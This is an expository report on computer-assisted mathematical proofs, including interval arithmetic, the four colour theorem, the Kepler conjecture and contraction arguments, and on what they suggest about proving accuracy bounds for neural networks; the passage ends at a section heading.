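# What computer-assisted mathematical proofs teach about certifying neural network behaviour

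## What is being proved, and the ideas needed to follow it

A computer-assisted proof is a mathematical proof that relies partly on a computation too long to do by hand. The best-known early example is the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem. Researchers have recently begun to write such proofs about neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program performs some task well. Because training sets the weights, nobody knows at the outset how a trained network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out from the weights which algorithm the network carries out.

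That effort usually succeeds only in part. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe how researchers commonly study language models. They train a second, more readable network to imitate one piece of the model, then interpret the imitation, which matches the original only approximately. This leaves an explained part and an unexplained remainder, which often looks like noise. What can researchers prove about the whole network when they understand only part of it?

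Mathematicians have often met a similar situation, where a general argument covers most of a problem and a computation shows that the rest cannot affect the result enough to make the theorem false.

### A general argument and a computation

The survey *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (Gómez-Serrano, 2018) describes two steps in proving a theorem about differential equations with a computer. A mathematician first reduces the theorem to a list of conditions that together imply it. A computer then checks the conditions rigorously. They are usually inequalities, because an inequality with some room to spare can be verified despite small errors in the arithmetic, while an exact equation generally cannot.

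A simple example comes from a review of these methods by Rump (2010). A square matrix A is invertible if some other matrix undoes its effect. Suppose we want to prove this for a matrix A with a thousand rows. Let R be any matrix of the same size, and let I be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If the absolute values of the entries in each row of RA − I add up to less than 1, A is invertible. A human proves this once, for all A and all R. A computer then finds a suitable R for the particular A and checks the row sums.

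Ordinary numerical software can supply R as a rough guess at the inverse. The software does not have to be trusted, because a bad R makes the check fail and cannot produce a false theorem. Similarly, *Unimodality of Forest Independence Polynomials* (2026), a proof in combinatorics, takes candidate constants for its argument from numerical searches that are not part of the proof.

A failed check proves very little, though. If one row sum comes out at 1.3, A may still be invertible, and a better R might show it. Rump writes that if the conditions do not hold, "nothing can be said". Similarly, a disappointing bound for a network may mean that the network is bad or that the proof is weak.

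Proofs in this style are now routine. For example, *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) combines analytic arguments with a finite set of explicit inequalities that a computer checks. *Curves of constant width and Lebesgue's covering problem* (2026) takes a similar approach in geometry, and presents its proof as part of a line that includes the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

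### The same two pieces for a network

The rest of this report uses the version for networks from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The setup consists of a network M, a probability distribution D over inputs paired with their right answers, and a rule for scoring each output. In the paper's experiments, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the accuracy. The theorem to prove is that the average score of M over D is at least some number b.

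The proof has two components:

- C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is an argument that, for any weights whatever, the number C returns is at most the true average score of the network with those weights.

The whole proof consists of Q and the record of running C on the weights of M, and b is the output of that run. Q doesn't depend on the particular network, so if C were run on a network with random weights, the bound would still be true, though probably very low. The checking programs in *Unimodality of Forest Independence Polynomials* work the same way. Each comes with a theorem, proved for arbitrary data, that a positive result is correct. Unlike the check in Rump's matrix example, C returns a number instead of a yes or no, so when things go badly the output is a vacuous bound, a true but useless statement such as "accuracy is at least 0%".

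That vacuous bound is one extreme, and it needs no computation because accuracy cannot be negative. At the other extreme, C runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. The bound is then exact, but the computation soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If an input is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of 64, there are 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which a computer can manage for a small network. For sequences of twenty symbols, there are about 10³⁶ inputs.

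A proof can fall between the extremes without using any understanding of the network. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross pointed out to Filan that C can run the network on half of the inputs and count the other half as wrong. For a network that is always right, this proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. Plotting the proven accuracy against the computation for other fractions gives a straight line, from zero accuracy with no computation to the true accuracy with the full computation. A compact proof, one that takes far less computation to check than running every input, is interesting when it proves a higher accuracy than this line gives for the same computation.

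Length and tightness make the comparison precise. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of computation in the record of C, because any reasonable Q is tiny compared with the network's weights. Length includes only the time to check the proof and excludes any time spent studying the network beforehand, even months. Tightness is b divided by the true average score.

Making C shorter tends to loosen the bound, because a short C cannot treat inputs one at a time. It has to handle many together, or replace part of the network with an approximation that takes less computation, and it then lacks the exact value of whatever it skipped. Since Q must hold for any weights, C has to allow for the worst value that the skipped quantity could take. In what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation, the calculation sets the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt the score most. This gives a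 worst-case bound, which holds however the unknown terms combine. Understanding the network helps in choosing which parts C can skip without loosening the bound much.

This does not yet work end to end for language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains how to build such a proof from an automatically learned description of a model's internal features. With current descriptions, the method gives useful bounds inside individual layers of a small language model, but the error terms are so large that the bound on the whole model is vacuous.

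### Three kinds of claim

The theorem above concerns average performance over a stated distribution. An accuracy of at least 95% over 16.8 million equally likely inputs allows more than 800,000 wrong answers, and they could all be of one kind without contradicting the theorem. The choice of D therefore matters as much as b. Gross and colleagues can change D to some extent after proving a bound, because their proofs split the inputs into groups and bound the score in each group before averaging. Someone who cares more about one group can give it more weight, but the bound may be worse.

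Proofs about distributions also exist for networks with continuous inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. Their method divides the input space into pieces and identifies ones that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe pieces carried 97% of the probability and the unsafe pieces 1%, the probability of a safe output would lie between 97% and 99%.

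Most work on verifying networks aims at a different claim, correctness on every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) expresses this as the claim that, for all x in a set X, the output f(x) has some property ψ. The verifier looks for a counterexample and proves the claim by establishing that none exists. In a typical case, X is the set of all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel, and ψ is the property that the label stays the same. The field is established and has a yearly competition, which had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

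A region claim covers every point in X, without exception, and nothing outside it. Ladner and Althoff use one to bound a remainder directly. They take a region around the internal values that a sentence and its paraphrases produce in a language model, and prove a limit on how far a readable imitation can differ from the original anywhere in that region. For an early layer of GPT-2, the largest discrepancy in any coordinate was typically below 1, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own internal values. The discrepancies were larger in later layers, and the verifier was not the cause, because direct searches for bad inputs also found larger discrepancies there. They had to build the region separately at each layer because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

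A statistical estimate from samples takes less work than either kind of proof. A tester draws inputs at random, runs the network and counts failures. If 3,000 independent samples contain no failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This works for a network of any size, and for many purposes it is enough. But a failure that occurs on one input in a million has only about a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 samples, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the tendency to miss rare events as the main weakness of sampling.

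Guarantees can also be hard to obtain. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares the two approaches on networks that predict settings for a power grid. It first measures violations of the grid's limits on test data, then computes bounds over the whole range of inputs. For some outputs of the conventionally trained networks, the bounds grew so loose that verification became impractical. They tightened only after the training was changed.

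### Calculating with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the standard tool for making a computation rigorous. It replaces each number by a range that certainly contains it. If x lies between 1 and 2, and y between 3 and 5, then:

- x + y lies in [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]
- y − x lies in [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [1, 4]
- x · y lies in [1, 2] · [3, 5] = [3, 10]

When one interval is subtracted from another, the lowest possible result is the low end of the first minus the high end of the second, and the highest is the high end of the first minus the low end of the second. The program also rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so with three decimals 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The true value stays inside the final interval however long the calculation is, so a final interval wholly above zero proves that the quantity is positive.

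However, the intervals can grow much wider than necessary. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This happens because the rule uses only the two ranges, not the fact that both stand for the same number. In effect, it gives the range of x − y when x and y vary separately, which is an easier problem. An easier problem whose answer must bound the answer to the original is called a relaxation, and much of the skill in these proofs lies in choosing relaxations whose bounds are not too loose.

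How much precision is lost depends on how one writes the formula. Gómez-Serrano uses the example of 1 − x² for x between −1 and 1, where the true range is [0, 1]. Writing the formula with a square gives exactly [0, 1], writing it as 1 − x · x gives [0, 2], and writing it as (1 + x)(1 − x) gives [0, 4]. All three results are correct in that they contain the true range, but the last is four times as wide as it needs to be.

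When a calculation is repeated, the overestimation builds up. Rump computes the square root of 2 by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess x by x − (x² − 2)/(2x). With ordinary numbers, five steps give about 16 correct digits. With intervals, starting from [1.4, 1.5], five steps give [−12.2, 8.5]. The remedy is to compute m − (m² − 2)/(2X) instead, where X is the current interval and m is its midpoint, so that the interval occurs only once. From X = [1, 2], the midpoint is 1.5, the fraction is 0.25 divided by [2, 4], and the new interval is [1.375, 1.4375]. After four such steps, the interval determines the root to thirteen decimal places. A short calculus argument is needed to show that the new interval still contains the root.

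Splitting the input range into smaller pieces can also recover precision. Cutting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and computing x − x on each gives [−0.1, 0.1] every time, which is a tenth as wide as before but takes ten times the work. That is reasonable for one variable, but with a thousand variables, cutting each range into ten would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

Many computations in a neural network resemble x − x. The same input feeds many internal units, and later steps add and subtract their outputs, so large terms may nearly cancel. Interval arithmetic applied step by step does not track that these terms depend on the same input.

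### Layers, attention, logits and rank

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, called a vector, by matrices of weights. Many layers then apply a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks in later sections are mostly transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, whole numbers, and turns each token into a vector.

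Attention moves information between tokens. At each position the layer computes a score for every token up to that point, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the score, so a token that scores 2 higher than another gets a share e², or about 7.4, times as large. The layer also computes a vector from each token, averages these vectors using the shares as weights, and adds the result to the vector already at that position. In the standard terms, which Gross and colleagues use, the QK circuit sets the shares, the OV circuit determines what each token contributes, and the direct path carries the original vector around the attention step.

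The network outputs logits, one number for each possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the largest logit. Proving that a prediction is right therefore means proving that the right answer's logit exceeds every other one. This requires only the signs of the differences between the right answer's logit and the others, not their exact values, so bounds on the remainder can be enough.

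Rank measures how much independent information a matrix holds. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, but if it has rank one, 128 numbers describe it completely, 64 for the shared row and 64 for the multiples. Trained networks often contain matrices that are close to rank one, but not exactly. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6.1) is the rank-one matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), plus a remainder whose only non-zero entry is 0.1.

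The singular value decomposition does this systematically. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, whose sizes are the singular values. If researchers keep the first piece as the explained part, the second singular value bounds the error from dropping the rest, because multiplying the remainder by a vector of length 1 gives a vector no longer than that value.

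## Reducing a problem to a finite list of cases: the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

A compact proof about a network has to handle many inputs together. The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture are harder versions of this problem, because each is a claim about infinitely many objects. In both proofs, a human argument reduces the problem to a finite list of cases, and a computer checks each case.

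### Minimal counterexamples

The four colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border get the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it took 11 years for anyone to show that it was wrong (Quanta Magazine, *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using several of Kempe's ideas.

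A map is easier to work with when each country is replaced by a dot, called a vertex, and an edge joins any two vertices whose countries share a border. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Extra edges can only make colouring harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, which are drawings in which every region, including the one outside, has three sides.

Now suppose the theorem is false. Some triangulations then need more than four colours, and among these we can pick one with as few vertices as possible. This is a minimal counterexample. Four colours suffice for everything smaller than it, and the proof uses this fact to show that it cannot exist. Two definitions organise the argument:

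- A configuration is a small arrangement of vertices with stated degrees. It is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it.
- A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation that might be a minimal counterexample contains at least one of them.

An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them but cannot contain a reducible configuration.

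### A reducible case: the vertex of degree 4

The simplest configuration is a single vertex of degree 3. Removing it leaves a smaller graph, which can therefore be coloured with four colours. The vertex's three neighbours use at most three of these colours, so a fourth is free for the vertex when we put it back.

With a vertex v of degree 4, this works only if two of the neighbours share a colour. Otherwise the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, say in that order around v. Kempe's idea was to recolour part of the map to free a colour. The red neighbour and every vertex connected to it by a path of only red and blue vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain gives another correct colouring, because every vertex next to the chain but outside it is green or yellow.

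If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue throughout the chain. The red neighbour turns blue, which leaves v with no red neighbours, so v can be red.

If the chain does include the blue neighbour, the swap doesn't free a colour for v, because the red and blue neighbours just exchange colours. But the chain then contains a path of red and blue vertices between these two neighbours, which forms a closed loop with v. The green neighbour is on one side of the loop and the yellow neighbour is on the other. A chain of green and yellow vertices cannot cross the loop, so the chain that starts at the green neighbour never reaches the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in that chain turns the green neighbour yellow, so v can be green.

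*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument as a first example of the method. Kempe thought he could treat a vertex of degree 5 in much the same way, with two swaps. According to Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that making both swaps at once is not always valid. One swap can alter the chain the other depends on. Nobody has repaired that step directly. The later proofs replace the single vertex of degree 5 with many larger configurations that contain such vertices.

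### Why some configuration must appear

To find an unavoidable set, mathematicians count. Let a triangulation have V vertices, E edges and F regions. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Every region has three edges and every edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Multiplying Euler's formula by 6 and replacing 6F by 4E gives

6V − 2E = 12.

The degrees of the vertices add up to 2E, because each edge has two ends. So if we give each vertex of degree d a charge of 6 − d, the charges add up to 12, however large the triangulation is.

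A vertex of degree 5 has charge 1, a vertex of degree 6 has charge 0, and vertices of higher degree have negative charge. We have already ruled out degrees 3 and 4 in a minimal counterexample, and lower degrees are no harder to rule out. A minimal counterexample therefore has at least 12 vertices of degree 5, and more if any vertex has degree above 6.

We can infer little from that alone about what surrounds those vertices. We can learn more with discharging, a method invented by Heinrich Heesch that moves charge between nearby vertices by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so at least one vertex must end with a positive charge. If we can show that a vertex ends with a positive charge only when a configuration from the list is close by, the list is unavoidable.

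Wilson illustrates this with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904. If every vertex has degree at least 5, then some vertex of degree 5 is next to a vertex of degree 5 or 6. Suppose not. Every neighbour of a degree-5 vertex then has degree at least 7. Let each degree-5 vertex send a charge of 1/5 to each of its five neighbours. This has the following effects:

- A vertex of degree 5 ends with 1 − 5 × 1/5 = 0.
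- A vertex of degree 6 sends and receives nothing, so it stays at 0.
- A vertex of degree 7 starts with −1. Its neighbours form a ring in which each is joined to the next, and no two degree-5 vertices are joined, so at most three of the seven have degree 5. The vertex ends with at most −1 + 3/5 = −2/5.
- A vertex of degree d, where d is 8 or more, has at most d/2 neighbours of degree 5. It ends with at most 6 − d + d/10, which is −1.2 for d = 8 and lower for larger d.

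No vertex has a positive charge, yet the charges add up to 12. This is a contradiction, so one of the two pairs must appear somewhere.

Wernicke's set is unavoidable, but his pairs are too small to be shown reducible by the kind of argument that works for a vertex of degree 4. The smallest useful configuration whose vertices all have degree 5 or more is the Birkhoff diamond, four vertices of degree 5 that form two triangles sharing an edge. Full proofs need many larger configurations and more complicated rules for moving charge, but they use the same contradiction.

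The degrees of vertices have no upper limit, so these proofs must still reduce infinitely many neighbourhoods to finitely many. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994) does this with one crude estimate. It shows that, unless a listed configuration appears, no neighbour sends a vertex of high degree more than 1/2. A vertex of degree d then ends with at most 6 − d + d/2, which is zero or less once d is at least 12. A short argument by hand covers degrees 5 and 6, so the computer only has to check degrees 7 to 11.

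For those degrees, the proof starts with almost nothing specified about the vertices around the central one, then splits into cases. It might first split on whether a certain neighbour has degree 5 or degree 6 or more. A case is finished when it must contain a listed configuration, when the charge at the centre cannot be positive, or when it repeats an earlier case up to symmetry. Otherwise the proof splits it again, a method called branch and bound.

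### What the computer checks

A larger configuration requires repeating the degree-4 argument many times. The vertices around the configuration form its ring. The Birkhoff diamond has a ring of six vertices, and Wilson counts 31 ways to colour it, treating colourings as the same if they differ only by renaming the colours. Sixteen of these extend directly to the four vertices inside, and suitable swaps turn each of the other 15 into one of those 16.

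A program does this in rounds. It first marks the ring colourings that extend to the inside. In each later round, it marks any colouring that some swap is certain to turn into one marked earlier. It stops when a round marks nothing new, and the configuration is D-reducible exactly when every colouring has been marked.

The program has no information about the map beyond the ring, so it cannot determine which ring vertices a Kempe chain connects. It has to consider every pattern of connections that the chains could make without crossing, and find a useful swap in each. The vertex of degree 4 had two patterns, one in which the red-blue chain joined opposite neighbours and one in which it did not. This is a worst-case argument about the rest of the map, restricted to patterns in which chains do not cross. If chains could cross, the degree-4 argument would fail.

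Each extra ring vertex roughly triples the number of colourings. Wilson gives 7,381 for a ring of 11 and 199,291 for a ring of 14. In the 1960s, Heesch and Karl Dürre needed about six hours of computer time for a typical ring of 12 and could not process a ring of 14. Heesch expected about ten thousand configurations, and they estimated that checking them all might take 50,000 hours. By the 1990s, Robertson and colleagues could usually process a ring of 14 in less than a minute.

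Some configurations fail the direct check but are still reducible. Mathematicians replace the configuration with something smaller, for example by shrinking a few edges to points, and colour the smaller map. Only certain ring colourings can arise in this way, so only those have to lead to a colouring of the original. Configurations that pass this weaker test are called C-reducible. Shrinking an edge may leave a vertex joined to itself, which makes the map impossible to colour, so each C-reducible configuration also needs a check that the replacement avoids this.

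In Appel and Haken's proof, the computer checked reducibility and people checked the discharging by hand. The discharging took up most of the written proof and was very tedious to follow. Robertson and colleagues tried to read the proof, soon gave up and spent a year developing their own. They wrote the long part of their discharging argument, about 13,000 lines, in a form that a program could check. On a workstation of the time, checking reducibility took about three hours and checking the discharging cases took about 20 minutes. People still had to prove that these two computations together imply the theorem.

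### What the different proofs traded

Later mathematicians have kept Heesch's plan and changed the balance between its parts.

| Proof | Configurations | Kinds of reducibility | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,834, later about 1,480 | D and C, with varied replacements | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | D, and C with at most four edges shrunk | 32 | 14 |
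| Steinberger | 2,822 | D only | 42 | 16 |
| Inoue and colleagues | 8,202 | D only | 42 | 18 |

The figure 1,834 comes from *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. Papers differ slightly on the length of the shortened list. Inoue and colleagues give 1,482. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, the 1996 announcement by Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, gives 1,478, and *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gives 1,476. The 1996 announcement and Steinberger both count 487 rules for Appel and Haken, while the full paper by Robertson and colleagues gives only "more than 300".

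The drop from 487 rules to 32 came from a change in how charge moves. Appel and Haken's rules always send charge from a vertex of degree 5 to one of degree 7 or more. If the receiving vertex ends up with too much, another rule has to redirect some of the charge at its source. Robertson and colleagues also let vertices of degree 7 and 8 pass charge on, so a few simple rules applied in sequence can have a complicated combined effect.

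Their choice of 633 configurations was a compromise. A more powerful kind of reducibility brought the list down to 591, but it took much more computing time and seemed to rule out a fast method for colouring actual maps. Allowing every kind of C-reduction gave 609, but they considered the safety check too complicated and dangerous to do by hand. A longer list in this range makes the human argument simpler, but they would have needed about 700 configurations if they had shrunk at most three edges, and about 900 if they had shrunk at most one, apart from a handful of exceptions.

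Steinberger used only D-reducible configurations, which need no safety check, so his proof is simpler to explain but takes longer to verify. About 90% of the configurations that Robertson and colleagues tried were either C-reducible or D-reducible, but only about half were D-reducible. He also needed larger rings, and checking his configurations took about 10 hours. Printed in full detail, his discharging argument runs to over 13 million lines, compared with over 3 million for the earlier one. Steinberger calculates that someone reading a line a second, nine hours a day, would need more than a year for his and more than three months for theirs.

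Earlier proofs guarantee one place where a map can be reduced. Inoue and colleagues prove that the number of such places grows in proportion to the map's size, so they can shrink the map by a fixed fraction at each stage and colour it in nearly linear time. For this stronger result they had to find configurations even where the charge is zero, and more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods remained after the human argument. Their program sorts these neighbourhoods into groups as it goes. Each group must be narrow enough for one analysis to cover, but not so narrow that there are too many groups. The whole computation takes a couple of hours on 256 processor cores.

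### Slack in the list

A proof by cases is complete only when every case is settled. According to Wilson, Haken had earlier reduced the Poincaré conjecture to 200 cases and settled 198 of them, but he had no proof because he could not settle the other two. When he contacted Heesch in 1967, he was afraid that the same thing had happened with Heesch's ten thousand configurations.

A failed case is easier to replace in the four colour proof. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls a private conversation in which Haken told him that if one of the configurations proved not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. Lipton compares this to engineers building a bridge stronger than it needs to be. He was writing more than thirty years after the conversation, but experiments by Robertson and colleagues support Haken's claim. They tested 15,165 plausible configurations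 and could reduce 14,051, about 93%. If one configuration fails, the neighbourhoods that relied on it usually contain another reducible one. One can also enlarge the failed configuration or change a discharging rule.

Mathematicians also used this freedom to find the lists. They begin with a rough set of rules, look for vertices that have positive charge but no reducible configuration nearby, and add a configuration or adjust a rule. Robertson and colleagues chose most of their rules by trial and error. Steinberger points out that nothing guarantees in advance that the process will stop. The list, like the guess R in Rump's matrix test, can come from a search that nobody has to trust.

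The slack has limits. In the 1960s, E. F. Moore constructed a map with no reducible configuration of ring size 11 or less, so any list that works must include a configuration of ring size 12 or more. Even with this slack, if a listed configuration is not reducible, the proof has a gap until someone replaces that configuration and reruns the check.

### The Kepler conjecture: from infinite packings to one ball

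In 1611, Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74.05%. Thomas Hales proved this in 1998, with a contribution from his student Samuel Ferguson. Referees could not fully check the part of the proof done by computer, and a formal proof followed years later.

The Kepler conjecture concerns packings of infinitely many balls, whose positions can vary continuously. Density is a property of the whole packing, so adding or removing a single ball does not change it. Hales first had to replace the claim about density with one about each ball and its surroundings.

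In a packing of balls of radius 1, each ball's Voronoi cell is the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. In the cannonball pile, every cell has volume 4√2, or about 5.657. The ball inside has volume 4π/3, or about 4.189, so it fills about 74.05% of the cell. If no cell in any packing could be smaller than 4√2, the conjecture would follow immediately.

But some cells can be smaller. If twelve balls touch a central one at the corners of a regular icosahedron, the central cell is a regular dodecahedron with volume about 5.550, and the ball fills 75.5% of it. This arrangement cannot continue through space, so nearby cells have to be larger. The theorem is therefore true but cannot be proved by bounding each cell separately.

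Hales dealt with this by adding a correction to the volume of each cell. The correction depends only on the nearby balls, and over a large region the corrections almost cancel. The remainder grows at most in proportion to the region's surface area, while the total volume grows much faster, so the corrections don't affect the density in the limit. The conjecture then follows if every corrected volume is at least 4√2. The corrections work much like discharging, by transferring spare volume to crowded cells from their surroundings.

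Only finitely many balls fit within a fixed distance of a given one, so the new claim involves finitely many coordinates. The central inequality in a later, reorganised version of the proof is especially simple. With one ball's centre at the origin, every other centre at a distance from 2 to 2.52 has a weight that falls linearly from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that these weights never add up to more than 12.

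In the cannonball pile, twelve balls touch the central one and the next are 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12. Interval arithmetic could not show that the total stays at or below 12 for nearby arrangements, because any rounding would push the upper end past 12. But no single weight exceeds 1, so twelve or fewer centres cannot give a total above 12, and a counterexample needs at least 13. A separate argument shows that it has at most 15, which leaves at most 45 coordinates, or 42 if we ignore rotations.

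### From graphs to linear programs

Forty-two variables are far too many for simple subdivision, so Hales needed to divide the arrangements into types first.

He joined each pair of surrounding centres that were close together, at most 2.52 apart in the later version, and projected the connections onto a sphere around the origin. The lines do not cross, so they form a graph on the sphere, much like the maps above. A human argument shows that the graph of any counterexample has certain properties, such as limits on how many triangles and quadrilaterals can meet at a vertex. A program then generated every graph with these properties, about 5,000 in the 1998 proof.

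Each graph still stands for infinitely many arrangements, because the balls can shift without changing which ones are joined. To rule out a graph, Hales used linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. The variables include the distances between centres and the angles in the graph. Some relations between them are linear. For example, the angles around a vertex add up to 360 degrees. Hales replaced the nonlinear relations, such as the formula that gives an angle of a triangle from the distances, with linear inequalities that hold for every possible arrangement.

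The linear program is a relaxation because it allows every real arrangement with that graph and also many combinations of lengths and angles that no arrangement has. Hales could eliminate the graph if the program's maximum was too small for a counterexample. Otherwise, he had to improve the relaxation.

Linear bounds tighten quickly when the range is subdivided. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and we want a linear upper bound for x². The line x is such a bound, and at x = 1/2 it is too high by 1/4. If we halve the range and use a separate line on each half, the largest error falls to 1/16, and each further halving divides it by four again. Hales could similarly split a case according to whether a distance was in the lower or upper part of its range, and use tighter inequalities in each half. The 1998 proof involved about 100,000 linear programs, many with 100 to 200 variables. Some arrangements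 were too close to the limit for this method, and Ferguson handled an especially difficult one separately.

The linear inequalities, of which there were hundreds, also need proof. A typical one concerns the tetrahedron formed by the origin and the corners of one triangle of the graph. It gives a lower bound on some angle or volume of the tetrahedron as a linear expression in its six edge lengths. A program uses interval arithmetic to evaluate the difference between the two sides over a box of possible lengths. If the resulting interval is wholly positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program cuts the box and tries again on each part, using bounds on derivatives to keep the number of parts down. Cutting each of the six ranges into ten pieces gives a million boxes, which a computer can handle. The linear programs then combine the inequalities into a bound for the whole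 arrangement, so nobody has to subdivide all 42 dimensions at once.

### Choosing cases for a network

Both proofs group objects by the features that determine how the argument proceeds. The proof of the four colour theorem groups vertices by the degrees of the vertices near them, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture groups arrangements of balls by which balls are close together. Someone who wants to prove a bound for a network should similarly group inputs that its mechanism treats alike.

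A hypothetical network might read twenty symbols from an alphabet of 64 and report whether the first symbol occurs again, by comparing each later symbol with the first and adding up the matches. We could sort its roughly 10³⁶ possible inputs by their first symbol and by the number of repeats, from 0 to 19, which makes 64 × 20 = 1,280 cases. Within each case, the explained part of the calculation gives nearly the same result for every input. Sorting by the last symbol would make only 64 cases, but the right answer would be yes for some inputs in each case and no for others, so no single argument about the output could cover a whole case.

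The margin in each case determines how closely we must analyse the remainder. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer's logit 5 ahead of the other, and each of the 19 later symbols can reduce this lead by at most 0.2 through effects we do not understand. Together they can reduce it by at most 3.8, so the right answer still wins, whether or not the effects cancel. If the lead were only 3, the same bound would be too weak to prove the case, even if the network were right on every input in it. It would then make sense to split only that case further, perhaps by where the repeats occur.

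A failed case is less serious for a neural network than it was for Haken, at least when the theorem is about average accuracy. If inputs fall in that case with 1% probability, we can count them all as wrong and lower the bound by at most one percentage point. Proving 198 cases out of 200 might still give us a useful theorem. But Haken could replace a configuration that didn't work, and Hales could choose his corrections to make the inequalities easier. Someone with a trained network can choose the cases and the method of bounding, but the margins depend on the weights, and larger margins may require training the network again.

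## Working from an approximate solution and controlling how errors grow

The four colour and Kepler proofs end in a finite list of checks, but many other problems ask whether an equation has a solution with certain properties. The solution is often a function that nobody can write down exactly, and a computer can find only an approximate solution. The amount by which an approximate solution fails to satisfy the equation is called its defect. To prove that an exact solution lies nearby, mathematicians need a small defect and a bound on how strongly errors grow near the approximate solution.

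### Defect and slope

Take the equation x = cos x and the guess 0.739. The cosine of 0.739 is about 0.739142, so the defect is about 0.000142. A graph would show whether an exact solution exists nearby, but the argument below also works when the unknown is a function.

Write the equation as x = F(x). A solution is a fixed point of F, a value that F leaves unchanged. Let x₀ be the guess, and consider the region of all points within a distance r of it. The contraction theorem has two conditions:

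- For some number q below 1, and any two points x and y in the region, F(x) and F(y) are at most q times as far apart as x and y.
- The defect d, which is the distance from x₀ to F(x₀), is at most (1 − q)r.

If both hold, F has exactly one fixed point in the region, and it lies within d/(1 − q) of the guess.

To see why, apply F repeatedly, starting from x₀. The first step covers a distance d, the second at most qd, the third at most q²d, and so on. The total distance is at most d(1 + q + q² + …) = d/(1 − q). Because this total is finite, the points approach a limit, and F leaves that limit unchanged.

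For the cosine, q bounds the size of the slope, which is at most 0.718 between 0.7 and 0.8. The true solution therefore lies within 0.000143/0.282, or about 0.00051, of the guess. Interval arithmetic makes each of these numbers rigorous.

The true solution is 0.739085, about six times closer to the approximate solution than the bound guarantees. The slope is negative, so the steps alternate in direction and partly cancel. The theorem gives another worst-case bound because it uses only the size of the slope and adds the steps as if they all went the same way.

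If the best available slope bound is 1.1, the sum 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + … grows without limit and the argument proves nothing, however small d is. There may be no solution. For example, let F(x) = x + x² + c with c positive. The defect at the guess 0 is c, which could be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but x = F(x) requires x² = −c, which no real number satisfies. The slope of F is 1 + 2x, which exceeds 1 immediately to the right of the guess.

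A slope above 1 does not rule out a solution either. The map F(x) = 5x − 4 has slope 5 and the fixed point 1, although applying F repeatedly moves other points away from it. We can instead use another map with the same fixed points, such as G(x) = x − (F(x) − x)/4. If we knew only that the slope of F was between 4.8 and 5.2, the slope of G would still lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The 4 is a rough guess at the slope of F minus 1 and, like the matrix R in Rump's test, does not have to be proved accurate.

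Rump's test uses the same method. To solve Ax = b, we can repeatedly replace x by x − R(Ax − b). Each step multiplies the error by I − RA, and the row sums bound how much the error can grow.

### Lanford's proof: one direction that expands

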